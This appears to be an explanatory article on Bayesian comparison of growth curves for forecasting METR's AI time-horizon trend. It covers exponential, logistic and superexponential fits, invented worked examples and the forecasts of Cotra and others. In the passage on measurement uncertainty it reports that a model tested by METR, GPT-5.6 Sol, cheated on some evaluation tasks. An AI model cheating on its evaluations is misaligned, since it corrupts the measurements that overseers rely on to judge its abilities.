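# Bayesian comparison of exponential, logistic and superexponential growth curves

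## Growth curves, short data series and the basics of Bayesian comparison

A growth curve is a formula for how a quantity rises over time. Several curves often fit the same measurements about equally well, so statisticians need a way to compare them. In a Bayesian comparison, the analyst states how probable they believe each curve is, calculates how probable the measurements would be if that curve were correct, and revises the initial probabilities accordingly.

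Demographers and epidemiologists have long had to choose between exponential, logistic and superexponential growth curves. People who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same choice with little data. The best-known trend line in the field comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, fitted it to data from just twelve models.

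### The curves

Let y be the quantity and t the time in years. Base-2 logarithms are convenient because one unit on the log scale is one doubling.

| Curve | Formula | Growth rate over time | Look on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | log2 y = a + bt | constant, at b doublings a year | straight line |
| Logistic | y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))) | r(1 − y/K), which falls from r towards zero | straight at first, then flattens at log2 K |
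| Quadratic on a log scale | log2 y = a + bt + ct², with c above zero | b + 2ct doublings a year, which rises steadily | parabola bending upward |
| Shrinking doublings | log2 y = a + ln(1 − st/d) / ln(1 − s) | rises without limit as t nears d/s | bends upward towards a vertical wall |
| Hyperbolic | y = A / (T − t)^k | k/(T − t), which rises without limit as t nears T | bends upward towards a vertical wall |

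An exponential grows at a constant proportional rate, so its doubling time is also constant. If b is the number of doublings per year, the doubling time is 1/b years. A quantity that doubles every seven months has b = 12/7, or about 1.7, and grows by a factor of about 3.3 each year.

Logistic growth begins almost exactly like exponential growth at rate r. The proportional growth rate then falls as y/K, the share of the ceiling K already reached, rises. At the inflection point, date m, the quantity is half its ceiling and its proportional growth rate is half of r. After that the curve levels off.

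The last three rows of the table are superexponential because their proportional growth rate rises, which shortens the doubling time. The quadratic is the mildest of them. Its curvature c measures how fast the log-scale line bends, and c = 0 gives the exponential. With b = 1.7 and c = 0.2, the doubling time falls from seven months to just under five after two years. The quadratic stays finite at every date, but a parabola has a lowest point, so y falls before it rises. With these numbers, the low point comes a little over four years before the start date.

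In the fourth curve, the first doubling takes a time d, and every later one takes a fixed share s less than the one before. With d = 7 months and s = 10%, the doublings take 7 months, then 6.3, then 5.7. The first n doublings take d(1 − (1 − s)^n)/s, so ten of them need about 46 months, while an exponential would need 70. As n grows, the total approaches d/s, which is 70 months here, so the curve becomes infinite at a finite date, called its finite-time singularity.

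Hyperbolic growth does the same, and the two formulas describe one family. A curve whose doubling time shrinks by a share s with each doubling is a hyperbola with k = ln 2 / −ln(1 − s). Shrinkage of 10% corresponds to k of about 6.6. In the plain hyperbola, where k = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the last. The choice between the two forms depends mostly on whether a forecaster has opinions about s, the shrinkage in doubling times, or about p, the growth exponent in the feedback equation dy/dt = ry^p. The exponent p equals 1 + 1/k.

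### Prior, likelihood, posterior and prediction

A straight trend line is enough to introduce the Bayesian terms. Suppose a forecaster has five invented measurements of some AI capability, taken half a year apart, of 17, 28, 79, 119 and 239 minutes. Their base-2 logs are 4.1, 4.8, 6.3, 6.9 and 7.9. If growth is exponential, each log equals a + bt plus a random error, where t is the time in years from the middle measurement. Suppose also that the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of half a doubling, so about two thirds of measurements fall within a factor of 1.4 of the line. The unknown parameters are then the level a and the slope b.

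The *prior* is a probability distribution over the parameters that the forecaster chooses before using the data. If earlier experience points to a doubling time near seven months, a suitable prior for b is a normal distribution centred on 1.7 doublings a year with a standard deviation of 0.5. The forecaster has no strong view about the value of a, so picks a prior so broad that it hardly affects the result.

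The *likelihood* is the probability of the five measurements given particular values of a and b. It is the product of five normal densities, one for each point's distance from the line. It peaks at the ordinary least squares line, where a = 6.0 and b = 1.94. From these data alone, the standard deviation of the slope b is 0.32.

Multiplying prior by likelihood, and rescaling so that the total probability is one, gives the *posterior*: what the forecaster should believe about a and b after seeing the data. With normal distributions this reduces to a weighted average, where each source of information has a weight of one over its variance. The prior on the slope has weight 1/0.5² = 4 and the data have weight 10, so the posterior mean is

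(4 × 1.7 + 10 × 1.94) / 14 = 1.87 doublings a year,

with a standard deviation of 0.27. As a doubling time this is 6.4 months, with a 95% interval from 5 to 9.

Forecasters usually care more about the next measurement than about b. The *posterior predictive distribution* for that measurement averages the forecasts of every possible line, weighted by the posterior, and then adds the measurement error. Two years after the last data point (t = 3), the forecast has a median of about 52 hours and a 95% interval from 14 to 195 hours. The variance on the log scale is 0.94, of which uncertainty about the slope contributes 0.64, measurement error 0.25 and uncertainty about the level 0.05. The slope's contribution grows with the square of t, so it accounts for most of the variance in a long forecast.

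The analysis so far assumes a straight line. A forecaster who doubts this can add a second model with a curvature term ct² and a prior on c, or a third with a ceiling, and then apply Bayes' rule to the models as well as to their parameters. Each model has a *marginal likelihood*, which is the probability it gave to the observed data, averaged over its prior. Models with higher marginal likelihoods become more probable relative to the others.

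### Three kinds of AI series

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the simplest quantity to plot. It is a count, with a true zero and no built-in maximum. Kwa and colleagues recount its early history. In 2018, Amodei and Hernandez at OpenAI found that the compute used in AI training had doubled about every 3.4 months since 2012. Sevilla and colleagues later found that growth had sped up around 2010, with the start of deep learning. So even this series has at least one bend if it starts before around 2010.

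Compute measures what developers put into a model, while benchmarks measure what the model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, and its score is usually the share that a model gets right. Because that score cannot exceed 100%, progress on any single benchmark has to level off, whatever happens to the underlying ability. Models now approach the maximum score on benchmarks quickly, and if an early model fails every question while a later one answers them all correctly, their scores don't show how far apart their abilities are.

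Indices get around this by combining benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, uses item response theory, a technique from educational testing. In its basic form, the theory assigns each test-taker an ability and each item a difficulty, and the odds of success depend on the gap between the two. The statistician estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the test results. Two models with no useful benchmark in common can still be placed on one scale if other models link them. The scale has no natural units, because shifting or stretching all the abilities and difficulties together leaves every prediction unchanged. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write that the ECI can include many benchmarks because it doesn't tie ability to an external measure, but that this also makes the resulting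 number harder to interpret. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has units of equal size, which matters for any claim about the shape of a curve.

METR's time horizon uses an external scale, human working time. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an AI model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to the expert's working time, not the model's. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks that the agents complete.

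### How METR computes a time horizon

The calculation has two stages, and release dates enter only in the second.

For the first stage, METR needs tasks with known human completion times. The 2025 paper used 170 of them, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest took a person about a second, and the longest about 30 hours. METR hired professionals with around five years' experience, collected more than 800 timed attempts, and used the geometric mean of the successful times on each task as its length. Researchers estimated the time for tasks with no usable attempts. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and an automatic scorer marked every run as a success or a failure.

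Longer tasks defeat models more often, and METR describes this decline with a logistic curve for each model:

probability of success = σ((log h − log t) × β),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), t is here the human time for the task, and h and β are the two numbers to estimate. When t equals h the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls away on either side. METR (2026) gives the horizon at any other success rate p as

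h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

For 80% success this comes to h × (1/4)^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A fivefold gap implies a β of about 0.86, and a model with that β would succeed on about 12% of tasks ten times longer than its 50% horizon and fail on about 12% of tasks ten times shorter. OpenAI's model o3 had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes in the paper, so a fivefold gap would put its 80% horizon at around 22 minutes. Both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, so they are not separate measurements. METR points out that better results on the hardest tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon by flattening the slope.

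This logistic curve is unrelated to logistic growth. It shows how one model's probability of success, at one point in time, varies with task length. Its limits of 0 and 100% are the limits of any probability and put no ceiling on h. Horizons could grow exponentially, grow faster than that, or level off, and each model's success curve would still be S-shaped. Nguyen and Fithian stress that the first stage does not use release dates, so the exponential pattern in the published chart is an empirical finding rather than an assumption of METR's success model.

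The second stage is an ordinary regression. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against the date the developer announced the model. The slope gives the doubling time. A straight line on a log scale is an exponential curve, which METR chose after finding that linear and hyperbolic curves fitted the 2025 data much worse. To estimate uncertainty, METR uses the bootstrap and no prior. It resamples the task families, tasks and runs 10,000 times, repeats the whole calculation each time, and reports the spread of the results.

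The slope of the trend is much more certain than any single model's horizon. Error bars on one model's horizon have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, but most of that error is common to all models, because an unluckily hard set of tasks lowers every horizon together without changing the slope much. The data also span nearly twelve doublings, from GPT-2's horizon of about two seconds in 2019 to o3's 110 minutes, so an error of one doubling at either end changes the average pace by less than a tenth. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis treating human times as uncertain instead of fixed. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, while counting failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%. Without more data from METR, the reanalysis could not test whether stronger professionals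 tended to get the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

### The published doubling times

In March 2025, METR first estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kwa and colleagues later revised their paper to include o3, released that April, and found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. They already suspected that the pace had picked up, because o3 was clearly above the trend line and a fit to only the models of 2024 and early 2025 gave an earlier date for month-long tasks. But that fit used just seven frontier models, and they put little confidence in it. By August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated doubling times of around 185 days during 2024 and 135 days during 2025.

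Early in 2026 METR released version 1.1 of the measurements, with 228 tasks and twice as many that take a person eight hours or more. It re-estimated 14 models, 11 of which had been state of the art, and kept the old figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Version 1.0 had by then grown to 33 models, 17 of them state of the art. METR published the two sets of doubling times together:

| Models released | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
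|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days (162–223) | 196.5 days |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days (129–211) | 130.8 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days |

The widely quoted "about four months" is the 130.8-day doubling time in the middle row, which covers models since 2023. In version 1.1, the estimated doubling time for horizons from 2024 on is roughly three months. That estimate is based on fewer than 11 state-of-the-art models, and METR gave no interval for it.

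Part of the change between versions comes from the tasks. On the new set, the horizons of two GPT-4 models fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper. METR says the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so version 1.1 measures a slightly different thing. Until 3 March 2026, METR's code also mistakenly included a penalty term in the logistic fits, and correcting this changed the published horizons again.

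The differences down each column are more interesting than those across the rows. If growth were exactly exponential, the starting year would make no difference apart from noise. Under version 1.1, the doubling time falls by more than half as the window shortens. Steady acceleration would produce that pattern, but so would a single abrupt change in the growth rate around 2024, with exponential growth before and after. Chance is harder to rule out in the shortest window, where one or two unusual models can change the fitted slope.

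By May 2026 the public data had grown to cover 26 models, but the newest estimates were the least precise. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimated time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few tasks in the set are long enough to distinguish between models this capable, and METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

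METR responded with a larger revision in November 2026, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It added much longer tasks and open-ended ones that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker where success is hard to check. For instance, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful.

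## Why the choice of curve dominates long-range forecasts

Two curves can nearly match over the range of the data and still differ by a factor of thousands a few years later. An invented series shows this best because we know its true curve, unlike the one behind METR's horizons.

### Twelve points with a hidden bend

Suppose a laboratory measures some AI capability in the middle of every quarter for three years, which gives twelve measurements. Each one has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation (σ) of 0.5 doublings. If t is the time in years from the middle of the window, the window runs from −1.5 to 1.5. The true curve is

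log2 y = a + 2t + 0.3t²,

so the curvature c is 0.3 doublings per year squared. The growth rate, 2 + 0.6t, climbs from 1.1 doublings a year at the start to 2.9 at the end, and the doubling time drops from eleven months to about four. That is a dramatic acceleration, and a straight line nevertheless fits these twelve points quite well.

The window is symmetric around t = 0, so the best straight line has a slope of 2, the same as the curve's slope in the middle. Its level rises by the average of ct². Over a window of length L the average of t² is L²/12, so the gap between curve and line at any date is

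c(t² − L²/12).

The curve lies 0.225 doublings below the line in the middle of the window and cL²/6 = 0.45 doublings above it at either edge, where the gap is largest. The first and last measurements fall about six weeks inside the edges, where the gap is only 0.34 doublings, less than the typical error of a single measurement.

An analyst who fits a parabola has to estimate c from these small gaps. The standard error of c is σ divided by the square root of the summed squared deviations of t² from its average. For points spread evenly over the window, the variance of t² is L⁴/80 − L⁴/144 = L⁴/180, so with n points

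standard error of c = σ√180 / (L²√n) = (0.5 × 13.4) / (9 × 3.46) = 0.215.

Summing over the twelve actual dates gives 0.219, so the formula is close enough. The true curvature is therefore about 1.4 standard errors from zero (0.3/0.215). Over many repetitions of the same history, a conventional 5% significance test would detect the bend only 29% of the time, and the best-fitting parabola would bend downward 8% of the time. Even when the estimate equals the true value of 0.3, the Bayes factor between line and parabola is close to one for any moderate prior on c.

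The same gap formula applies after the data end. Five years past the end of the window t is 6.5, and the gap is 0.3 × (42.25 − 0.75) = 12.45 doublings, a factor of about 5,600. Over those five years the line predicts 10 doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase. The true curve rises by 22 doublings, which is about four millionfold. (The remaining 0.45 is the gap that already existed when the window closed.)

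Curves that fit real horizon data about equally well can also diverge in the long run. The blog *AGI Progress Journal* fitted several curves to METR's horizon data for frontier models and found that an exponential explained 97.8% of the variance, while a logistic and an accelerating curve each explained 97.5%. The exponential fit used only models from 2024 on, so these percentages are only roughly comparable. The logistic levels off at a horizon of about 17 days, while the other two curves have no ceiling.

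### Uncertainty within a curve and between curves

The law of total variance separates two sources of doubt about a forecast:

total variance = average variance within each curve + variance between the curves' central forecasts.

With two curves, of probability w and 1 − w, whose central forecasts differ by Δ, the second term is w(1 − w)Δ².

Take a forecaster who has seen the twelve points and now thinks c = 0 and c = 0.3 equally likely. Within either curve, the forecaster is unsure of the level and the slope, and the next measurement will have its own error. Together these come to 0.25 + 0.25/12 + 0.25t²/9, or about 0.27 + 0.028t². The term between the curves is ¼ × 0.3² × (t² − 0.75)². Both are in squared doublings:

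| Years after the window | Within curves | Between curves | Between, as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 13% |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.61 | 2.98 | 83% |
| 5 | 1.44 | 38.75 | 96% |

The between-curve variance overtakes the within-curve variance about nine months after the last quarter. Uncertainty about the slope adds variance in proportion to t², while disagreement over the bend adds it in proportion to t⁴. A strong opinion about which curve is right makes little difference. Even if the forecaster gives the bent curve only a 10% chance, disagreement between the curves still accounts for 91% of the variance at five years.

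A variance also describes this forecast poorly. At five years, each curve's forecast has a standard deviation of 1.2 doublings, and the two centres are more than twelve doublings apart, so the combined distribution has two peaks. The average of the two forecasts falls between them, where the probability is negligible under either curve.

The split between within-curve and between-curve variance depends on how the forecaster defines the rival models. If the second model estimates c freely from the data alone, uncertainty in c gives its five-year forecast a standard error of 0.215 × 41.5 = 8.9 doublings, all of which counts as within-curve variance. The between-curve share then never quite reaches half, however long the forecast. But the total variance is larger than before, and almost all of it still comes from uncertainty about the curvature.

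Error bars on a published trend usually cover only the first kind of variance. METR's interval of 162 to 223 days for the doubling time since 2019 implies between 8.2 and 11.3 doublings in five years. Its 131-day estimate for models since 2023 implies 14, well outside that range. The interval fairly describes how precisely the data determine the slope if one straight line fits the whole period, but it was not meant to cover the possibility that no single line does.

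### More measurements or more years

The laboratory could estimate the bend more precisely by measuring more often, but the formula for the standard error suggests that this would be slow. The error falls with the square root of the number of points, but with the square of the length of the window. Over a longer window, the bend takes the curve further from a straight line, which makes it easier to detect.

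| Design | Points | Window | Standard error of c | True c in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 3 years | 0.215 | 1.4 |
| Four more points, same window | 16 | 3 years | 0.186 | 1.6 |
| Four more points, one more year | 16 | 4 years | 0.105 | 2.9 |
| Twice the points, same window | 24 | 3 years | 0.152 | 2.0 |
| Same number, twice the window | 12 | 6 years | 0.054 | 5.6 |

The laboratory would need 192 measurements to match the last row within the original three years. Even small changes in spacing matter. Moving the first and last of the twelve points to the edges of the window would reduce the exact standard error from 0.219 to 0.188.

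A forecaster can lengthen the window by waiting, which makes the forecast less useful, or by adding older data. Older data help only if growth was already following the same curve. METR's series goes back to GPT-2 in 2019, but if the growth rate jumped around 2024, the early points come from a different process, and a parabola fitted to the whole series reflects that jump rather than any steady acceleration.

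Often there are no older data to add. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures of AI progress but not on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems. Epoch AI warned that it had little statistical power to detect a break on this benchmark, because it had only about a year of scores from before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers may also have paid less attention to the skills WeirdML V2 tests, since it gives models no external tools. With so few earlier scores, it is hard to tell whether progress on the benchmark did not accelerate or the analysis missed the acceleration.

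### Cotra's forecast for 2026

A forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, shows the same problem over one year. On 14 January 2026 she predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile about 15 hours and her 80th about 40 hours.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, held the record at the time, at about five hours. Cotra explained in March that horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, which pointed to somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. AI Productivity's *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months* gives the long-run doubling time as 212 days, and at that pace five hours grows to about 19 in thirteen months. Cotra knew that recent growth might be faster and raised the median to 24 hours, which implies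 a doubling about every 5.8 months.

Other straight lines through the same chart would have given very different answers. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) appeared two weeks after the forecast. Extending its 131-day doubling time for models since 2023 gives 42 hours by the end of December, close to Cotra's 80th percentile, while its 89-day doubling time for models since 2024 gives 116 hours. Choosing how far back to start the line is also a choice about curvature, because a forecaster who uses only the recent slope has already accepted that the long series bends.

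The first test came within weeks, on 20 February, when METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The model had been released two and a half months after its predecessor. Because the estimate was so imprecise, Cotra relied more on the raw results. The suite had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person over eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. She concluded that agents would probably succeed at more than half of all 24-hour tasks by December, and raised her guess for the time horizon at the end of the year to over 100 hours.

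METR's revised measurements followed in November. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which relies on reporting by The Information, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. With that rate it is possible to divide up the miss, if a working week means 40 hours and the autumn models came about ten months after Opus 4.5:

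| | At the assumed rate (5.8 months) | At the later rate (3.6 months) | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 6.7 hours | 8.1 hours | about 12 hours |
| Autumn 2026 | 17 hours | 34 hours | about 40 hours |

In February the measurement was 0.8 doublings above the path that Cotra's median implied. The faster rate explains less than a third of this gap. The rest is noise, which here includes Opus 4.6 being an unusually good model for its date. The measurement's 95% interval reached down to 5.3 hours, so this one result could not have ruled out the assumed rate. By autumn the gap had grown to about 1.3 doublings, of which the faster rate explains roughly 1.05. The rate's share grew because an error in the rate accumulates every month, while noise does not accumulate from one measurement to the next.

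The division is approximate. The 3.6-month figure comes from a fit made after the event, presumably to some of the same models, which tends to understate the leftover noise. METR also changed its tasks between January and November. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the typical spread between people, would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error cancels out when growth is measured on a single set of tasks, but it might not cancel between the two sets.

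Measuring tasks by how long they take humans may also have affected the choice of growth rate. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks hardly become more difficult for AI as their human time rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Frontier models crossed that range mostly in 2023 and 2024, so their rapid growth in those years may partly reflect how little the difficulty increased. The increase from five hours to twelve was outside that range, so this effect cannot explain why the January forecast was too low.

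Noise can also enter a forecast through its starting point. Cotra's revised guess has horizons growing from 12 hours in February to 100 in December, which means doubling about every 3.5 months, almost exactly the rate in the November report. But a path that starts from Opus 4.5 and doubles every 3.6 months reaches only 8 hours in February and about 64 by the end of the year. The guess had a good growth rate but probably started too high, which makes it too high by the same factor at every later date.

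For some models, uncertainty in the measured horizon is now larger than any of these errors. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR used until November take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of the three measurements robust. The highest is more than four doublings above the lowest, which is over a year of growth even at the faster rate.

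Cotra also had a reason to expect the curve itself to change. Unlike a one-hour debugging job, a month-long software project can usually be split into parts that several people work on at once. A colleague at METR had therefore suggested that the time a large team needs may measure a task's difficulty better than the time one person needs. The two times are similar for tasks of up to about 20 hours but may diverge quickly beyond that. If the colleague is right, Cotra wrote, horizons measured in one person's time should start to grow superexponentially "about now". In November, Cotra (2026) added in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI was speeding up AI research, and that if that acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

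The steady 3.6-month doubling in METR's November results is little evidence against either argument. Over the nine months since February, a curvature of 0.3 would have moved the horizon away from a straight line by at most 0.03 doublings. Ten times that curvature would have moved it by 0.3 doublings, which is still less than the error on a single model's horizon estimate.

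## Fitting a logistic curve before growth has slowed

Few quantities can grow forever, so a forecaster has good reason to consider a logistic curve as well as an exponential. But the forecaster then has to estimate the logistic curve's ceiling, K, which is difficult when all the measurements lie far below it.

### What early measurements reveal about the ceiling

Every logistic starts out as an exponential. If E = Ke^(r(t − m)) is that exponential, the logistic formula becomes

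1/y = 1/E + 1/K, or equivalently y = E(1 − y/K).

The logistic is therefore below the exponential by exactly a fraction y/K of the exponential's value. At 1% of the ceiling, the gap is 0.014 doublings, far too small to detect in noisy data. It grows to 0.15 doublings at 10% of the ceiling and one full doubling at the inflection point.

The ceiling K enters the first equation only as 1/K, which is close to zero for every high ceiling. Early data can rule out low ceilings, because a quantity that has reached 100 and is still growing at full speed does not have a ceiling of 110. But they cannot distinguish a ceiling of 10,000 from one of 10 million or from no ceiling, so they set only a lower bound on K. As K increases, the likelihood levels off at its value for a pure exponential. A prior that is flat in log K up to infinity would therefore not produce a valid posterior, because the total probability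 would be infinite. If growth has not visibly slowed, any upper limit on K comes from the prior or from a constraint in the software.

An invented example shows how long this lasts. Suppose a capability's true ceiling is 128 hours, and an analyst measures the capability each time the early exponential doubles, with a standard error (σ) of half a doubling. The analyst considers five ceilings equally likely before measuring. To make the problem as easy as possible, suppose the analyst knows the early exponential exactly and every measurement falls on the true curve. The posterior probability of each ceiling is then proportional to its prior probability times e^(−S/2σ²), where S is the sum of the squared gaps, in doublings, between that ceiling's curve and the measurements.

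| Latest measurement | Share of true ceiling | K = 32 h | K = 128 h | K = 512 h | K = 2,048 h | K = 8,192 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 2% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 7.5 hours | 6% | 18% | 21% | 21% | 20% | 20% |
| 26 hours | 20% | 7% | 27% | 24% | 21% | 21% |
| 64 hours | 50% | under 1% | 72% | 18% | 6% | 4% |
| 102 hours | 80% | under 1% | over 99% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

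At 26 hours, the data mostly rule out the lowest ceiling but barely distinguish among the others. A second analyst who started with 70% probability on the two highest ceilings and only 8% on the true one would still have 68% on the highest two at that point. This analyst would give the true ceiling 45% at the inflection and over 99% by the last row.

In practice, analysts also have to estimate the level and slope, which makes the ceiling much harder to find. Eight of these measurements, ending at the inflection, are about 20 times more probable under the true logistic than under the exponential it started from. But they are only 1.4 times more probable under the true logistic than under the best-fitting exponential, which is slightly flatter and so matches most of the slowdown. A straight line on a log scale therefore still fits almost as well as the true curve, even though the relative growth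 rate has halved by the inflection.

*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) tabulates the likely errors in logistic fits, based on some 35,000 fits to simulated data that Modis made with Alain Debecker. As a rule of thumb, if the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the error in the ceiling is below 20% with 90% confidence (95% in Modis's later account of the same study). A single METR horizon can be wrong by a factor of two, so a series of them would not meet these conditions even if it had reached its inflection point.

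The fitted ceilings also tend to be too low. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, written after at least 15,000 fits to real series, warns that every fitting program has this bias and that noise makes it worse. The equation for 1/y suggests one reason. Noise can make the estimate of 1/K too high, which gives a low ceiling, or too low, in which case it may reach zero or go negative and leave no ceiling to report. The ceilings that forecasters do report will then be low more often than high. Modis compensated by fitting each series several times with different weights and keeping the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast for American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later, an error he considered normal for data of that quality.

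### Known ceilings and hypothetical ones

On a benchmark scored in percent, the ceiling K is 100%, so the forecaster doesn't have to estimate it. If the score p follows a logistic, the log odds ln(p/(1 − p)) rise linearly with time, and the forecaster needs to estimate only the slope and the date of the midpoint. Suppose scores climb from 5% to 20% in a year. The odds have gone from 1:19 to 1:4, a factor of 4.75. At that pace they reach 1:1 (a score of 50%) about 11 months later and 4:1 (80%) after about 21 months. This forecast needs no data from near the ceiling, but it assumes the curve is symmetric, an assumption that Richards curves and other generalised logistics relax.

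Scores on some benchmarks are already at or near the maximum. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the model's scores as 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (hard mathematics problems), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (reasoning) and 100% on ExploitBench (security). A far more capable successor could gain at most two points on any of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index has no maximum, so it can still rank the newest models. Lee reports index scores of 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 166 for GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

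Time horizons have no built-in maximum. Kwa and colleagues note that a future artificial general intelligence could technically have an infinite one. When the test runs out of long tasks and a model solves nearly everything, its estimated horizon becomes very uncertain instead of leveling off, because few failures remain to show where its success rate falls to half. In the extreme case, the estimate has no upper limit. A ceiling on horizons is therefore a hypothesis about AI development, for instance that a method has reached its limits or that developers can no longer afford to scale it up.

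### Steady growth from technologies that each level off

Even if every method does reach its limits, the total can keep growing exponentially. Suppose a new technology arrives every τ years, each follows a logistic, and each has a ceiling q times higher than the one before. If the chain is endless, the total is

y(t) = Σ Kqⁱ σ(r(t − iτ)), summed over all whole numbers i,

where σ(x) now stands for the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Moving forward by τ years turns each technology's term into the previous one's, multiplied by q. So y(t + τ) = qy(t), and the total is an exponential with a ripple. If each ceiling is ten times the last and a technology arrives every two years, the total doubles about every 7 months. Each technology must grow faster than the total while it is young, or the sum does not converge.

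A logistic fitted to the newest technology may get that technology's ceiling right and still badly underestimate the total reached with its successors. The handovers from one technology to the next have to be well timed, and Modis calculated that growth is smoothest when the new process is 3% complete as the old one reaches about 90%. A chain of technologies can also end, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of the airspeed record. It rose through three or four generations of engine, from propellers through turbojets to ramjets, then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to develop the next one.

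### A sigmoid fitted to METR's horizons

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that AI may be near the end of such a chain. They fitted a single logistic (sigmoid) curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models in METR's data, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which came out on 19 November 2025. METR's original paper had put the inflection point of such a curve far in the future, but their fit put it on 6 June 2025.

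Their sigmoid has a mean squared error of 27 on these models, against 340 for METR's exponential. If the horizons are in minutes, as seems likely from the size of the errors, the typical error is about 5 minutes for the sigmoid and 18 for the exponential. But this comparison is biased towards the sigmoid, because it has an extra parameter and was fitted to minimise error in the horizon itself, while METR's curve was fitted to minimise error in the logarithm of the horizon.

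Ge and colleagues also propose a model in which the horizon is a product of two parts:

horizon = γ₁ × base ability × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning ability).

Base ability comes from training on large amounts of data. Reasoning ability comes from later training to think through problems at length, and is included only for models that use it. Both follow sigmoids, with estimated inflection dates of 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The rapid growth of 2025 would therefore come mainly from reasoning, as growth in base ability slowed.

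A theorem in the paper covers a simpler case, the product of k identical sigmoids with evenly spaced inflections. On a log scale, each sigmoid adds one unit to the growth rate until its inflection and almost nothing afterwards, so the growth rate at any time is roughly the number of technologies that have yet to reach their inflection. It falls from k to zero, and only new technologies can sustain it.

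The two-part model has a squared error of 204, compared with 2,875 for a version with exponential growth in both parts. This difference is only weak evidence for the sigmoid growth that Ge and colleagues infer from it, because the fitting procedure maximised the likelihood of the AI models' successes and failures on individual tasks instead of minimising squared error. METR's plain exponential, which is the exponential version with γ₂ set to zero, has a squared error of 340, so minimising squared error would have given the exponential version a score of 340 or lower.

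Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of the paper's limits. They evaluated every curve on the data used to fit it, and they call the comparison of errors unfair because the fits had different aims. They say the multiplicative assumption still needs testing and two components are a simplification. The plateau is also an assumption, since the model contains no third technology. They say they aim to show that existing forecasts are fragile and that a plateau is plausible. *Position*, the later version for the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, has a firmer title, "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially", and adds a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

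### The fitted ceiling and later horizons

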